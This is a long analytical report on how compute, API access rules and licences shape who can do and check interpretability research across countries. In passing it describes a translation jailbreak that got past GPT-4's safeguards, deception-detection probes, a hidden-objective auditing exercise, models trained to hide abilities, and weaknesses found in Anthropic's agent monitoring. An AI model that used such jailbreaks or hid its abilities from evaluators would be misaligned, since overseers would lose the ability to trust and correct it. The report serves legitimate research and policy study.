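Researchers who can afford the processors may still be unable to rent them. The large clouds commonly set a new customer's limit for high-end GPUs at zero, so the customer has to request an increase. A researcher also needs a payment card that the company accepts, which can be hard to get in countries where banks limit spending in foreign currency. These practices are not based on nationality, but they favour institutions with an established account and a finance office.

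Sanctions clauses do depend on who the customer is. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, makes customers guarantee that neither they nor anyone who owns or controls them is on a US, EU or UN sanctions list. A researcher in Tehran therefore cannot solve the problem by switching to a cheaper American cloud provider.

Amazon and Microsoft serve mainland China partly through data centres that Chinese partners operate, with accounts separate from the global ones. Bringing advanced processors into those data centres requires a US licence, so a researcher who wants H100s would normally look for a data centre abroad.

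### Closed models as research tools

Customers cannot read the activations of closed models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, whatever country they are in. When a provider refuses a customer in Shanghai, the refusal affects interpretability research indirectly, because researchers use closed models as tools for studying open ones.

One use is naming the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 do a similar job for single neurons in GPT-2. For a feature, the method works like this:

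1. The researcher collects passages of text in which the feature is most active.
2. A language model reads them and proposes a label, such as "names of French cities".
3. A model that has only the label predicts how active the feature will be in new passages.
4. The researcher compares the predictions with the real activations. A poor match means that the label is wrong or too vague.

Labelling a model's features by hand would take years. The dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B could have 131,072 features. At 2,000 tokens of text per feature, the labelling step alone needs about 262 million tokens, which costs about $260 at $1 per million tokens and $1,300 at $5. Many groups can afford that, but they need an automated connection, or API, because there are too many passages to paste into a chat window.

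Closed models also act as judges, for instance by marking which of thousands of answers an intervention made less honest. They also write code, and since many interpretability groups have no one who understands distributed computing, a good coding assistant may help them more than a labeller does.

An excluded group can use an open model for all these jobs, on rented processors or through a Chinese company's API. Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the best closed models on general tests, so the loss in quality is probably modest. Replacing a particular model in a replication is harder. If a paper used Claude to judge its results and a team in Shanghai repeats the experiment with another judge, the team cannot easily tell whether a different result comes from the experiment or the judge.

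The providers' terms also forbid some research on the closed models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, prohibit customers from using the service to train competing models or trying to reverse engineer it. A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bars customers from trying to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component" of the services.

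Such attempts can reveal a little of a model's internals. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used ordinary API requests to recover the final layer of weights from two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder. One layer is far too little for the Louvre experiment, which needs activations from the middle of the model.

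### Which countries and owners are accepted

OpenAI lists the places where it supports its API and may suspend accounts used elsewhere. In late May 2026 the list included India, Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia, but not China, Hong Kong, Russia or Iran. Google's June list of available regions for the Gemini API matched OpenAI's on all eight. The two lists differed on some poorer countries. Researchers in Afghanistan or Myanmar could use OpenAI's API but not Google's, while those in Venezuela could use only Google's.

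Access also varies between products. Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026) reports Google's March announcement that it was opening the Gemini web app in Hong Kong. Hong Kong was still missing from the API list three months later, although Google suggests that people outside the listed regions try Vertex AI, its service for business customers. A Hong Kong researcher could ask Gemini about one feature in the app but would need Vertex AI to label 131,072 features.

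People who live in a supported country can still lose access because of travel or how they pay. Users may be unable to log in while visiting an unsupported country, and paying with a method from one will get them blocked, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* (current in December 2026). A Chinese doctoral student in Munich could be blocked for paying with a card from a bank in China.

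Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) also bars organisations controlled by unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules from 12 November, which the company described as mostly clarifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the regional restriction covers organisations incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, and those majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations from one. Russian media presented this as a new ban on people who work abroad for Russian companies, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that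 the rule dated from the previous year.

OpenAI and Google have no such general rule. Both companies confirmed in a Financial Times investigation that they supply the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that OpenAI allows Chinese-owned customers in places where it can monitor them. However, OpenAI had cut off users linked to Alibaba in June because it suspected them of distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers.

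| Researcher | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a university in Shanghai | No | No | Not through the Gemini API |
| At a Chinese-owned laboratory in Singapore | No | Yes, if OpenAI can monitor use | Yes |
| A Chinese citizen at a German university | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The written rules in the table may not be enforced consistently. Anthropic's terms require customers to help it verify their identity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said their accounts were closed after they verified them with a Chinese passport, while others kept their access. The rules depend on location and ownership, so a passport alone should not be enough to close an account. These few reports don't show how often that happens, or whether those users had also connected from China.

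The companies are also restricting indirect access to their models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to people who use Claude through cloud companies and resellers. EconoTimes reported that on 20 November OpenAI began requiring approval for services that pass users' requests directly to its models. Some research groups use these services to compare many models through one account, and they may have to change supplier if theirs is not approved.

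OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes that give researchers free API credits. OpenAI particularly encourages people with little money or institutional support to apply to its *Researcher Access Program*, but only in countries its API supports. As of May 2025, Anthropic offered credits for safety research but not access to unreleased models, according to one of its help pages. The credits reduce a project's costs by paying for labelling and judging, but they don't give researchers white-box access.

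### Law, caution and security policy

The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that the sales in Singapore are legal because US controls apply to particular organisations and places, and Singapore is not restricted. Anthropic refuses the same kind of customer, so its ownership rule is stricter than the law.

| Restriction | Where it comes from |
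|---|---|
| No service to people or countries under US sanctions | Law |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | A US government order, which it lifted on 30 June |
| No Llama 4 rights in the EU | Caution about regulation, as Meta said of multimodal models in 2024 |
| No HunyuanImage 3.0 licence in the EU, the UK or South Korea | Probably caution about regulation |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Stated security policy, with a commercial element |
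| OpenAI's and Google's country lists | A mixture, mostly unexplained |
| Bans on reverse engineering and on training competitors | Mainly commercial protection |

Anthropic gives two security reasons for its rule: Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even through foreign subsidiaries, and those subsidiaries could use Claude to build products for the armed forces. It also fears that the subsidiaries could use distillation to compete with American and allied firms, which is partly a commercial concern.

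These reasons are not specific to interpretability. A Chinese-owned laboratory that wants Claude to label the features of an open model falls under the same rule as one that wants to copy Claude. Anthropic would find it hard to tell the two apart, since both might send hundreds of thousands of similar requests. Google, which bans distillation in its terms, acknowledged to the Financial Times that customers can easily get round restrictions based on geography alone.

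How quickly a restriction can change also depends on who imposed it. The June order lasted about three weeks (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic's commercial terms let it change its rules on 30 days' notice, or immediately in response to a change in the law. A researcher halfway through a three-year doctorate could lose access to the Anthropic model they use to judge their results, but would still have any open weights they had already downloaded.

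## How concentrated is the expertise, and is computing power the cause?

Programme rules, export controls and contracts make processors easier to get in some countries than in others. But countries' shares of the research match their shares of the hardware poorly, which suggests that access to processors does not decide where the experts are. The United States has a far larger share of the world's AI hardware than of its AI safety papers, while China's two shares are about equal.

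### Where the processors are

The best-known map is in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu at the University of Oxford. They checked the public websites of nine large cloud companies to see which "cloud regions", or clusters of connected data centres, offered AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions did, in 33 countries. Nine of those countries had only chips suited to running finished models, not to training new ones. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one.

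The United States, China and the European Union had similar numbers of the 132 regions (26, 22 and 27), but American companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. A researcher in Frankfurt who rents from a local data centre is therefore often renting from an American company.

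OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges a larger weakness in the map, which is that the method records which types of chip each place offers but not how many. A region with a few dozen processors counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The method also leaves out public supercomputers and data centres that companies keep for their own use.

The research group Epoch AI estimates AI computing power from customs records and domestic production figures. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, as of October 2026, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier count of large machines, put the shares at 75% and 15%.

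The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power.

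That implies a Chinese total of roughly 2 million H100s, enough to run 125,000 copies of Llama 3.1 405B at once on sixteen processors each. China therefore has enough hardware for interpretability, although a particular university may not. The same is true in the United States, where companies own most of the processors. Five American firms held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and university researchers have to pay to use it.

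Poorer countries have much less computing power. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48% of the world's people but 1% of the capacity of the world's 500 leading supercomputers, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. Renting from abroad has not yet filled the gap. In 2023, lower-middle-income countries bought about 2% of US cloud computing exports, and low-income countries bought almost none. The Decoder mentions Kenyan start-ups whose staff work at night, when foreign processors are cheaper to rent, and a computer scientist in Córdoba, Argentina, who does AI research on outdated chips in a converted classroom.

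### Where the papers come from

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University in Washington, has one of the broadest counts of AI safety research. It uses a machine-learning model to pick out AI safety articles from a database of hundreds of millions of publications, then credits each article to every country where at least one author's organisation is based. An article by a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford therefore counts towards the American total, and a joint article by Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing counts once for each country.

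ETO's *AI safety* page attributes 21% of the articles from 2019 to 2024 to the United States, 12% to China, 5% to Germany and 4% each to the United Kingdom and India. Among the most-cited 10% of articles, the American share rises to 30% and the Chinese share to 16%.

These figures omit papers published only in Chinese and research that organisations keep private, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. Some articles also don't list where their authors work, which lowers every country's share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that new safety work often appears as preprints and blog posts, and they had to search the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to assemble their own collection. Anthropic publishes most of its interpretability research on its own site, so the American share of this field is probably higher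 than 21%.

ETO's definition of safety is also very broad, and a good count of interpretability papers by country still seems to be missing. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is the closest thing to a census of the field. It used open-weight DeepSeek models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability was the largest topic within safety, with 761 of 2,182 papers. The study sorts papers by subject and method, not by country, and excludes workshops, preprints and company reports. Silva plans to release the data, so someone could use the authors' affiliations to count the papers by country.

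Research on AI bias is the nearest substitute. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers and assigned each to the country of its first author, who has usually led the work. The United States had 48.7% of them. Across the 52 countries with at least one paper, the Gini coefficient was 0.78, where 0 means every country publishes equally and 1 means a single country publishes everything. Including countries with no papers would make the figure higher.

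At least one author worked in the United States on 389 of the 692 papers, or 56%. Counting only first authors lowers that share by seven percentage points.

| What is counted | What decides the country | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, 2025 | Location of the data centre | 20% | 17% |
| The same regions | Home country of the cloud company | 66% | 30% |
| AI computing power added since 2022 | Where the chips ended up | 72% | 10% |
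| AI safety papers, 2019–2024 | Any author's organisation | 21% | 12% |
| Most-cited tenth of those papers | Any author's organisation | 30% | 16% |
| AI bias papers | First author's organisation | 49% | 7% |

### Testing the hardware explanation

Even if the countries with the most hardware also published the most papers, that would be weak evidence that hardware is the cause, because rich countries with large technology industries tend to have plenty of both. Comparisons within the data are more useful.

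The American share of first-authored papers varies between kinds of bias research. It is 58.3% in general fairness, which supplies definitions and methods to the other areas, and 45.2% in health care. Much of the work in general fairness consists of mathematics and experiments on small tables of data, which a laptop can handle, so a shortage of processors can hardly explain why the American lead is largest there.

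By ETO's figures, 13.9% of American AI safety papers and 13.5% of Chinese ones are among the most-cited tenth, although the United States has about seven times as much computing power. ETO also finds that Chinese organisations tend to have a smaller presence in AI safety than in AI research generally. Differences in what funders and universities value seem a likelier reason for this than a lack of chips, which would probably hold back other AI research more than safety research, because training new models takes far more hardware than studying finished ones.

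Export controls have not stopped Chinese interpretability research. In 2024, two years after the first controls, He and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai released *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 sparse autoencoders covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Training autoencoders takes a lot of computing power, but Llama 3.1 8B is small, so the project shows only that Chinese academics could get a moderate amount of it.

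Several other influential results came from small models and from places with little hardware:

- Geva and colleagues, mainly at Tel Aviv University, showed in 2021 that certain layers work like a memory, matching patterns in the text to likely next words. Their model had about 250 million weights.
- In 2022 Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research in California traced how GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, works out which of two people a sentence refers to.
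- Cunningham and colleagues, several of them in Britain, helped to establish sparse autoencoders in 2023 with models of 70 million and 410 million weights.

Any of these models fits on one gaming graphics card. Britain as a whole similarly has a marginal share of the world's AI supercomputing, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, but ranks third for highly cited safety papers. Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) describes Britain's influence as growing.

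All this evidence is seriously limited because it covers only people who managed to publish. It leaves out, for example, a student in Lagos who gave up because the university had no suitable processor. India may show a milder form of the problem. It produces nearly as many safety papers as Britain, but only 4.3% of them rank among the most-cited 10%, compared with 12.7% of British papers. Poor equipment could be the reason, but so could smaller grants or fewer well-known co-authors.

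In 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*, a paper on training models with university hardware. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower, and only about a tenth had access to H100s. The sample was small and included only people already working in the field. The survey shows that shortages were common in universities, including well-funded ones, but not how much they contributed to differences between countries.

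UKRI's lotteries for Gateway computing time could provide a better test. Within each tier of applications, winners and losers should be alike on average, so comparing what they publish over the next two years would show what the computing adds. The result would apply to British groups, most of which have other resources, and the effect could be much larger for groups in Lagos.

### Jobs, money and mentors

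The leading closed models belong to companies with headquarters in or near San Francisco, though Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, is based in London. People who want to study these models' internals usually have to work for the companies. The companies also pay experienced researchers several hundred thousand dollars a year, more than ten times a British doctoral stipend. People who learn interpretability elsewhere therefore have a strong reason to move.

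Philanthropic money comes largely from the same area. The biggest private funder of AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It accepts applications from abroad, but applicants without references or earlier safety work are harder to assess, and newcomers in other countries are less likely to have either.

Training works in much the same way. Interpretability is a young field with few textbooks, and many people learn it by working alongside someone experienced. MATS, one of the main programmes, places newcomers with mentors for about three months, mostly in Berkeley and London. Participants also get a salary, contacts and a computing budget, so it is hard to separate the effect of computing power from that of the other benefits.

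Migration used to bring many researchers to these places, but it is falling sharply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The United States still has more of them than any other country. In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, a main route for skilled workers. If fewer people can move to where the mentors and processors are, the computing available in their own countries will matter more.

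Language probably plays a smaller part. Papers, code and online discussion are mostly in English, which slows many newcomers. But universities in India, Kenya and Nigeria teach in English and have produced little of the best-known work, while Israeli and Chinese groups have produced a good deal of it.

Britain is the most informative case because it has laboratories, funders and mentors but relatively little hardware, and its research does well. This suggests jobs and mentors explain more of the differences among countries already active in the field than hardware does. Hardware probably matters more for who gets started in poorer countries and who can study the largest models.

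### When the model had to be large

Some behaviours appear only in capable models, so researchers can't study them in small ones. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model. They found features connected with deception, flattery and security holes in code. The next year Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyming word before writing the line of verse that leads to it.

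The results of another Anthropic experiment depended even more on the model's capability. Lindsey (2025) inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The most capable models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best, but they correctly reported the inserted concept only about a fifth of the time. A researcher with a weaker model might have concluded that the ability did not exist.

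Outsiders could not have done this work first, however many processors they had, because Anthropic keeps the weights.

This is changing as open models catch up. Outsiders can now look for such abilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro if they have the hardware to run it. Hardware may therefore explain more of the concentration in the next few years than it has so far, at least for research that requires the most capable models.

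Some research on large models has already come from smaller countries. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, studied how Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights handle languages other than English. When a model translated from French to Chinese, its middle layers often favoured the English word before later layers favoured the Chinese one.

### What clustering costs and what it gains

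The Swiss result concerns a subject that a field of mostly English speakers could easily neglect. If models work partly through English concepts, a safety method tested only on English text may fail in Indonesian or Swahili. Researchers outside the places where a language is spoken can sometimes find such faults with machine translation. In 2023 three researchers at Brown University in the United States used Google Translate to put harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 refused almost all the English versions, but for 79% of the requests at least one translation got past its safeguards. But judging whether an answer in Zulu is insulting, or dangerous in a local dispute, takes someone who knows the place.

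Shrestha and colleagues, most of whom work in Nepal, make this argument about bias. They report that language models show biases in a Nepali setting that differ from those standard tests measure, and that methods developed in a few countries may not work elsewhere. They infer this danger from where researchers work and do not measure how often methods fail to transfer. Silva finds a related gap in safety research, where only 11% of the papers mention harm to people or social groups and about 1% use evidence from human participants. Silva attributes this to how the field defines safety, which distributing processors more widely would not change.

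Concentration can also narrow the range of methods. Sparse autoencoders took up a large part of the field's effort after 2023, largely because a few prominent teams had promising results with them. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler methods had done better at detecting harmful requests, and that it would give autoencoders lower priority. When most newcomers train under the same few mentors, fewer groups are likely to be developing alternatives while one method is popular.

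Governments have a more immediate need for people who can assess companies' claims about their models. Suppose a company tells a regulator in Jakarta that a classifier can detect deception in its model's activations with 99% accuracy. The regulator needs an adviser who knows to ask whether the experimenters trained the model to deceive, as in the sleeper-agent study. An adviser could learn this by reading published papers and working with a model that runs on one processor, so a country needs a few trained people for this more than it needs a supercomputer.

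Clustering also has benefits. Moretti (2021) found that American inventors produce more patents after moving to a city with many others in their field. He estimated that spreading inventors evenly across cities would reduce US patents by about 11%. Patents are not interpretability papers, but the likely reasons apply to both. People who work near each other can exchange unfinished ideas, find collaborators, learn methods that nobody has written down, and share expensive equipment and the engineers who keep it running.

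The small size of the field strengthens this argument. Silva's 761 papers over six years come to about 127 a year. An equal split among the 33 countries with AI cloud regions would give each country fewer than four papers a year, too few to sustain a research group in most of them. However, Moretti's effect comes from having many specialists in one city, and it doesn't require the leading cities to be in the same country. Tel Aviv and Shanghai already have groups large enough to train their own students, so the field could gain more of these centres without scattering its researchers.

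## Can outsiders check claims about a model?

Strong research groups in several countries can catch one another's mistakes if they have access to the same models. Access to open-weight models depends on hardware, money and contracts, and for closed models outsiders can study only what the developer agrees to show.

### Three kinds of check

Suppose a paper reports that a classifier can tell from the activations of Llama 3.1 405B when the model is deceiving a user. The researchers recorded one layer's activations as the model processed 10,000 answers of about 500 tokens each, half of them deceptive. The paper is imaginary, but real papers have reported similar results for smaller models.

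Another group could rerun the experiment, which would expose a coding mistake or a misreported number. It could also try the method on a different model to see whether the finding is specific to Llama. Or it could look for another explanation of the result. For example, if every deceptive answer came from a role-play, the classifier might have learned to recognise fiction rather than deception.

At the earlier estimate of 560 GPU-hours per billion tokens, recording these 5 million tokens takes about three GPU-hours. The human work takes much longer, so the figures in the table are based on a practised team reserving sixteen processors for eight hours a day. They include one day for the rerun, two for the other model and fifteen for the attempt to break the result.

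| Check | What the team needs | GPU-hours | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on Llama 3.1 405B | The same weights, and the authors' texts, labels and code | 128 | $512 |
| Repeat on DeepSeek R1 | White-box access to the second model, and a clear description of the method | 256 | $1,024 |
| Try to break the conclusion | The same weights, new texts, and freedom to make interventions | 1,920 | $7,680 |

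All three together take 2,304 GPU-hours and cost $9,216. The check most likely to overturn the finding costs fifteen times as much as the rerun.

Outsiders could rerun part of the study without large hardware. If the researchers published one averaged list of activations per answer, the file would be about 330 MB, and anyone with a laptop could retrain the classifier. That would test the analysis, but outsiders would still have to trust that the researchers had recorded the activations correctly.

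### The same paper in four cities

Imagine a university researcher in each of four cities who knows the methods but owns no server.

In Boston, the researcher can open an NDIF account. NDIF hosts Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, so all three checks could be free, with some waiting while the service swaps models. If the paper had studied Kimi K3, which is too big for NDIF's largest server, the researcher could have applied to NAIRR for a Start-Up award and had an answer in two weeks.

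The researcher in Munich can apply to EuroHPC for free computing time, though renting processors is quicker. The eDIF server in Ansbach has room only for a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 405B, which would not allow a true rerun. The licence for this model is not an obstacle. But if the paper had studied Llama 4 Maverick, the university's legal office might have blocked the check even with a suitable supercomputer available, because Meta's licence for that model excludes Europeans.

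The researcher in Nairobi is allowed to do the work. Kenyan universities can buy or rent H100s without a US licence, but they can't get computing time through NAIRR or EuroHPC. The full set of checks would cost roughly four times Kenya's annual GDP per person. A department might be able to pay $512 for the rerun but not for the remaining checks.

With a partner in the United States, a Nairobi group could use NDIF and ACCESS. But ACCESS requires the American lead to take a real part in the research, so the group could not use it to test an American finding entirely on its own.

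In Shanghai, the researcher can download NNsight and get the weights from a mirror site. Buying H100s requires a US licence. Renting sixteen of them abroad is far below the November rule's threshold, but a cautious data centre operator may still refuse the customer. A Chinese cloud company is the safer choice, though the code may need changes if its processors are also Chinese.

The Shanghai group also cannot label new answers in the same way if Claude was used to decide which answers were deceptive. It can reuse the published labels, but it cannot buy access to Claude, so it would have to use another judge, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

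| City | Main lawful routes | Computing cost of all three checks | Where the attempt may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | NDIF, NAIRR, ACCESS, rental | Nothing through a public service | At a model too large for NDIF |
| Munich | EuroHPC, German national computing, rental | Nothing with an award, or about $9,200 | At the licence, for some Meta and Tencent models |
| Nairobi | Rental, or NDIF and ACCESS with a US partner | About $9,200 without a partner | After the rerun, for lack of money |
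| Shanghai | Chinese clouds, or rental abroad | About $9,200 at international prices | At a data centre's refusal, or at labels that need a closed model |

### What happened when researchers checked

Published checks from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern much smaller models. They show that a result can be reproduced in a rerun but still fail a harder test.

In January 2025 Paulo and Belrose, of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, trained sparse autoencoders several times on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Only about 30% of the features recurred across runs. A group that reports a "deception feature" may therefore fail to find it again when it repeats its own method. The same month, Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained autoencoders on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Standard automatic scores rated the resulting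 features about as interpretable as those from trained models.

Later that year, Hahami, Jain and Sinha at Harvard used Llama 3.1 8B to repeat Anthropic's experiment on whether a model can detect a concept inserted into its activations. They matched Anthropic's success rate of about 20%, which casts doubt on the idea that only very capable models can detect such insertions. When they changed the wording of the question, performance collapsed on closely related tasks. They thus reproduced a finding from a closed model, and showed how fragile it was, using a model that fits on one processor.

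Research on deception has developed similarly. In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research in London trained a simple classifier on activations from Llama 3.3 70B. It detected 95–99% of deceptive answers when set to a false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary conversations. In November, Kretschmar and colleagues released 72,863 examples of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, the largest with about 72 billion weights. Existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those a reader could not have identified from the conversation alone.

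None of these five studies used a model with 400 billion or more weights. This does not prove that the researchers lacked the hardware. Checks that failed for lack of hardware would also rarely have been published.

Acknowledgements give some clues about where a paper's computing came from. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) thanks NDIF for the use of its hosted models, which are also open to the researcher in Boston. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) used computing from AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run training programme.

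Poor record-keeping can also prevent outsiders from rerunning an experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that researchers traditionally write their experiments into the code that runs the model, so an outside group has to copy the whole setup to reproduce the work. Some authors now publish much more. The package that accompanies *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) contains the preregistered plans, the exact prompts, the analysis code and a map from each reported result to the files behind it. Barez and colleagues released notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey.

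### When the developer keeps the weights

If the deception paper had come from a company and studied its closed model, none of the four researchers could have rerun its experiments. They could have tried the method on an open model, but failing to reproduce the result there would not have shown that the company was wrong.

Access makes a practical difference. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The successful teams relied partly on the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the activations contributed.

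Outside evaluators of closed models mostly examine documents and test behaviour. The best-documented recent cases involve Anthropic and METR, a non-profit in Berkeley. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the part about models acting against their developer's intentions.

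The three METR researchers call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no experiments of their own for the review. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and judged the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

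After seeing examples that appeared in the internal report but not the public one, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither. The public therefore learned METR's opinion of the examples without seeing them.

METR's next assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, drew on far more evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff between August and October. It did not ask to use the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

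This time readers saw much less of the evidence behind the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

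Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. An outsider with only the public report could not have made that calculation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

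Evaluators have sometimes been able to use the models too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and shared raw "chains of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested the companies' most capable internal models. One of its researchers also spent several weeks inside Anthropic examining the software that monitors AI agents, and found weaknesses in it.

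Some METR staff have routinely worked inside Anthropic since October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and that the company gave up its veto. Anthropic can still remove some kinds of information, including details of its models' architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. If the risk teams have tools for reading activations, METR's staff can presumably use them too.

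The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also examines closed models by agreement with their developers. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given the institute versions of its models with some safeguards removed, as well as the chains of thought of its safety monitors. This is much more access than customers get, but less than white-box access.

The institute's clearest published work on internals uses models that it could run itself. In December 2025 it reported an exercise in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team, with access to the weights, could not reliably identify which ones. Even with full access to a model, then, a skilled checker may miss a fault, including one that colleagues planted.

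### What European law adds

Unlike METR and the British institute, the European Commission does not rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including models that foreign companies offer in the EU.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or when the office is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission may request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights or activations, but its wording looks broad enough to include them. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,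 whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice with more detail on how developers can comply. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should normally have independent outsiders evaluate a model before release. Exceptions include cases where a similar model has already proved safe or no qualified evaluator comes forward. Evaluation teams should get adequate access to the model, which may include its activations and gradients.

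Under the Code, a suitable number of outside evaluators should get free access after release to the most capable version of the model, its chains of thought and a version with few safeguards. The developer decides whether to provide this access over an API, on its premises or on hardware it supplies, and selects applicants by criteria it publishes. The Code doesn't require evaluators to be European, so the group in Nairobi could apply. But it probably couldn't rerun the deception experiment this way, because the Code doesn't call for access to activations.

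The Commission also needs experts to carry out official evaluations. It can draw on a scientific panel of up to 60, with most seats going to nationals of EU and neighbouring countries. The researcher in Munich would therefore have a better chance of taking part in an official evaluation of a closed model than colleagues in Boston, Nairobi and Shanghai.

### Governments that cannot inspect a model themselves

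A government without such powers can still test open-weight models for a few thousand dollars if it has skilled staff or can hire them from a university. It can also test the behaviour of closed models as an ordinary customer. To learn about a closed model's internals, it has to rely on the developer, on evaluators the developer has granted access, or on what the Commission chooses to publish.

Countries commonly rely on one another in technical regulation, and many accept aircraft that American or European authorities have certified. But after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, two days before the United States did. It could do so because it had its own aviation authority and was willing to disagree. Similarly, a government needs someone who understands a METR review to tell which of the review's conclusions rest on evidence that Anthropic removed.

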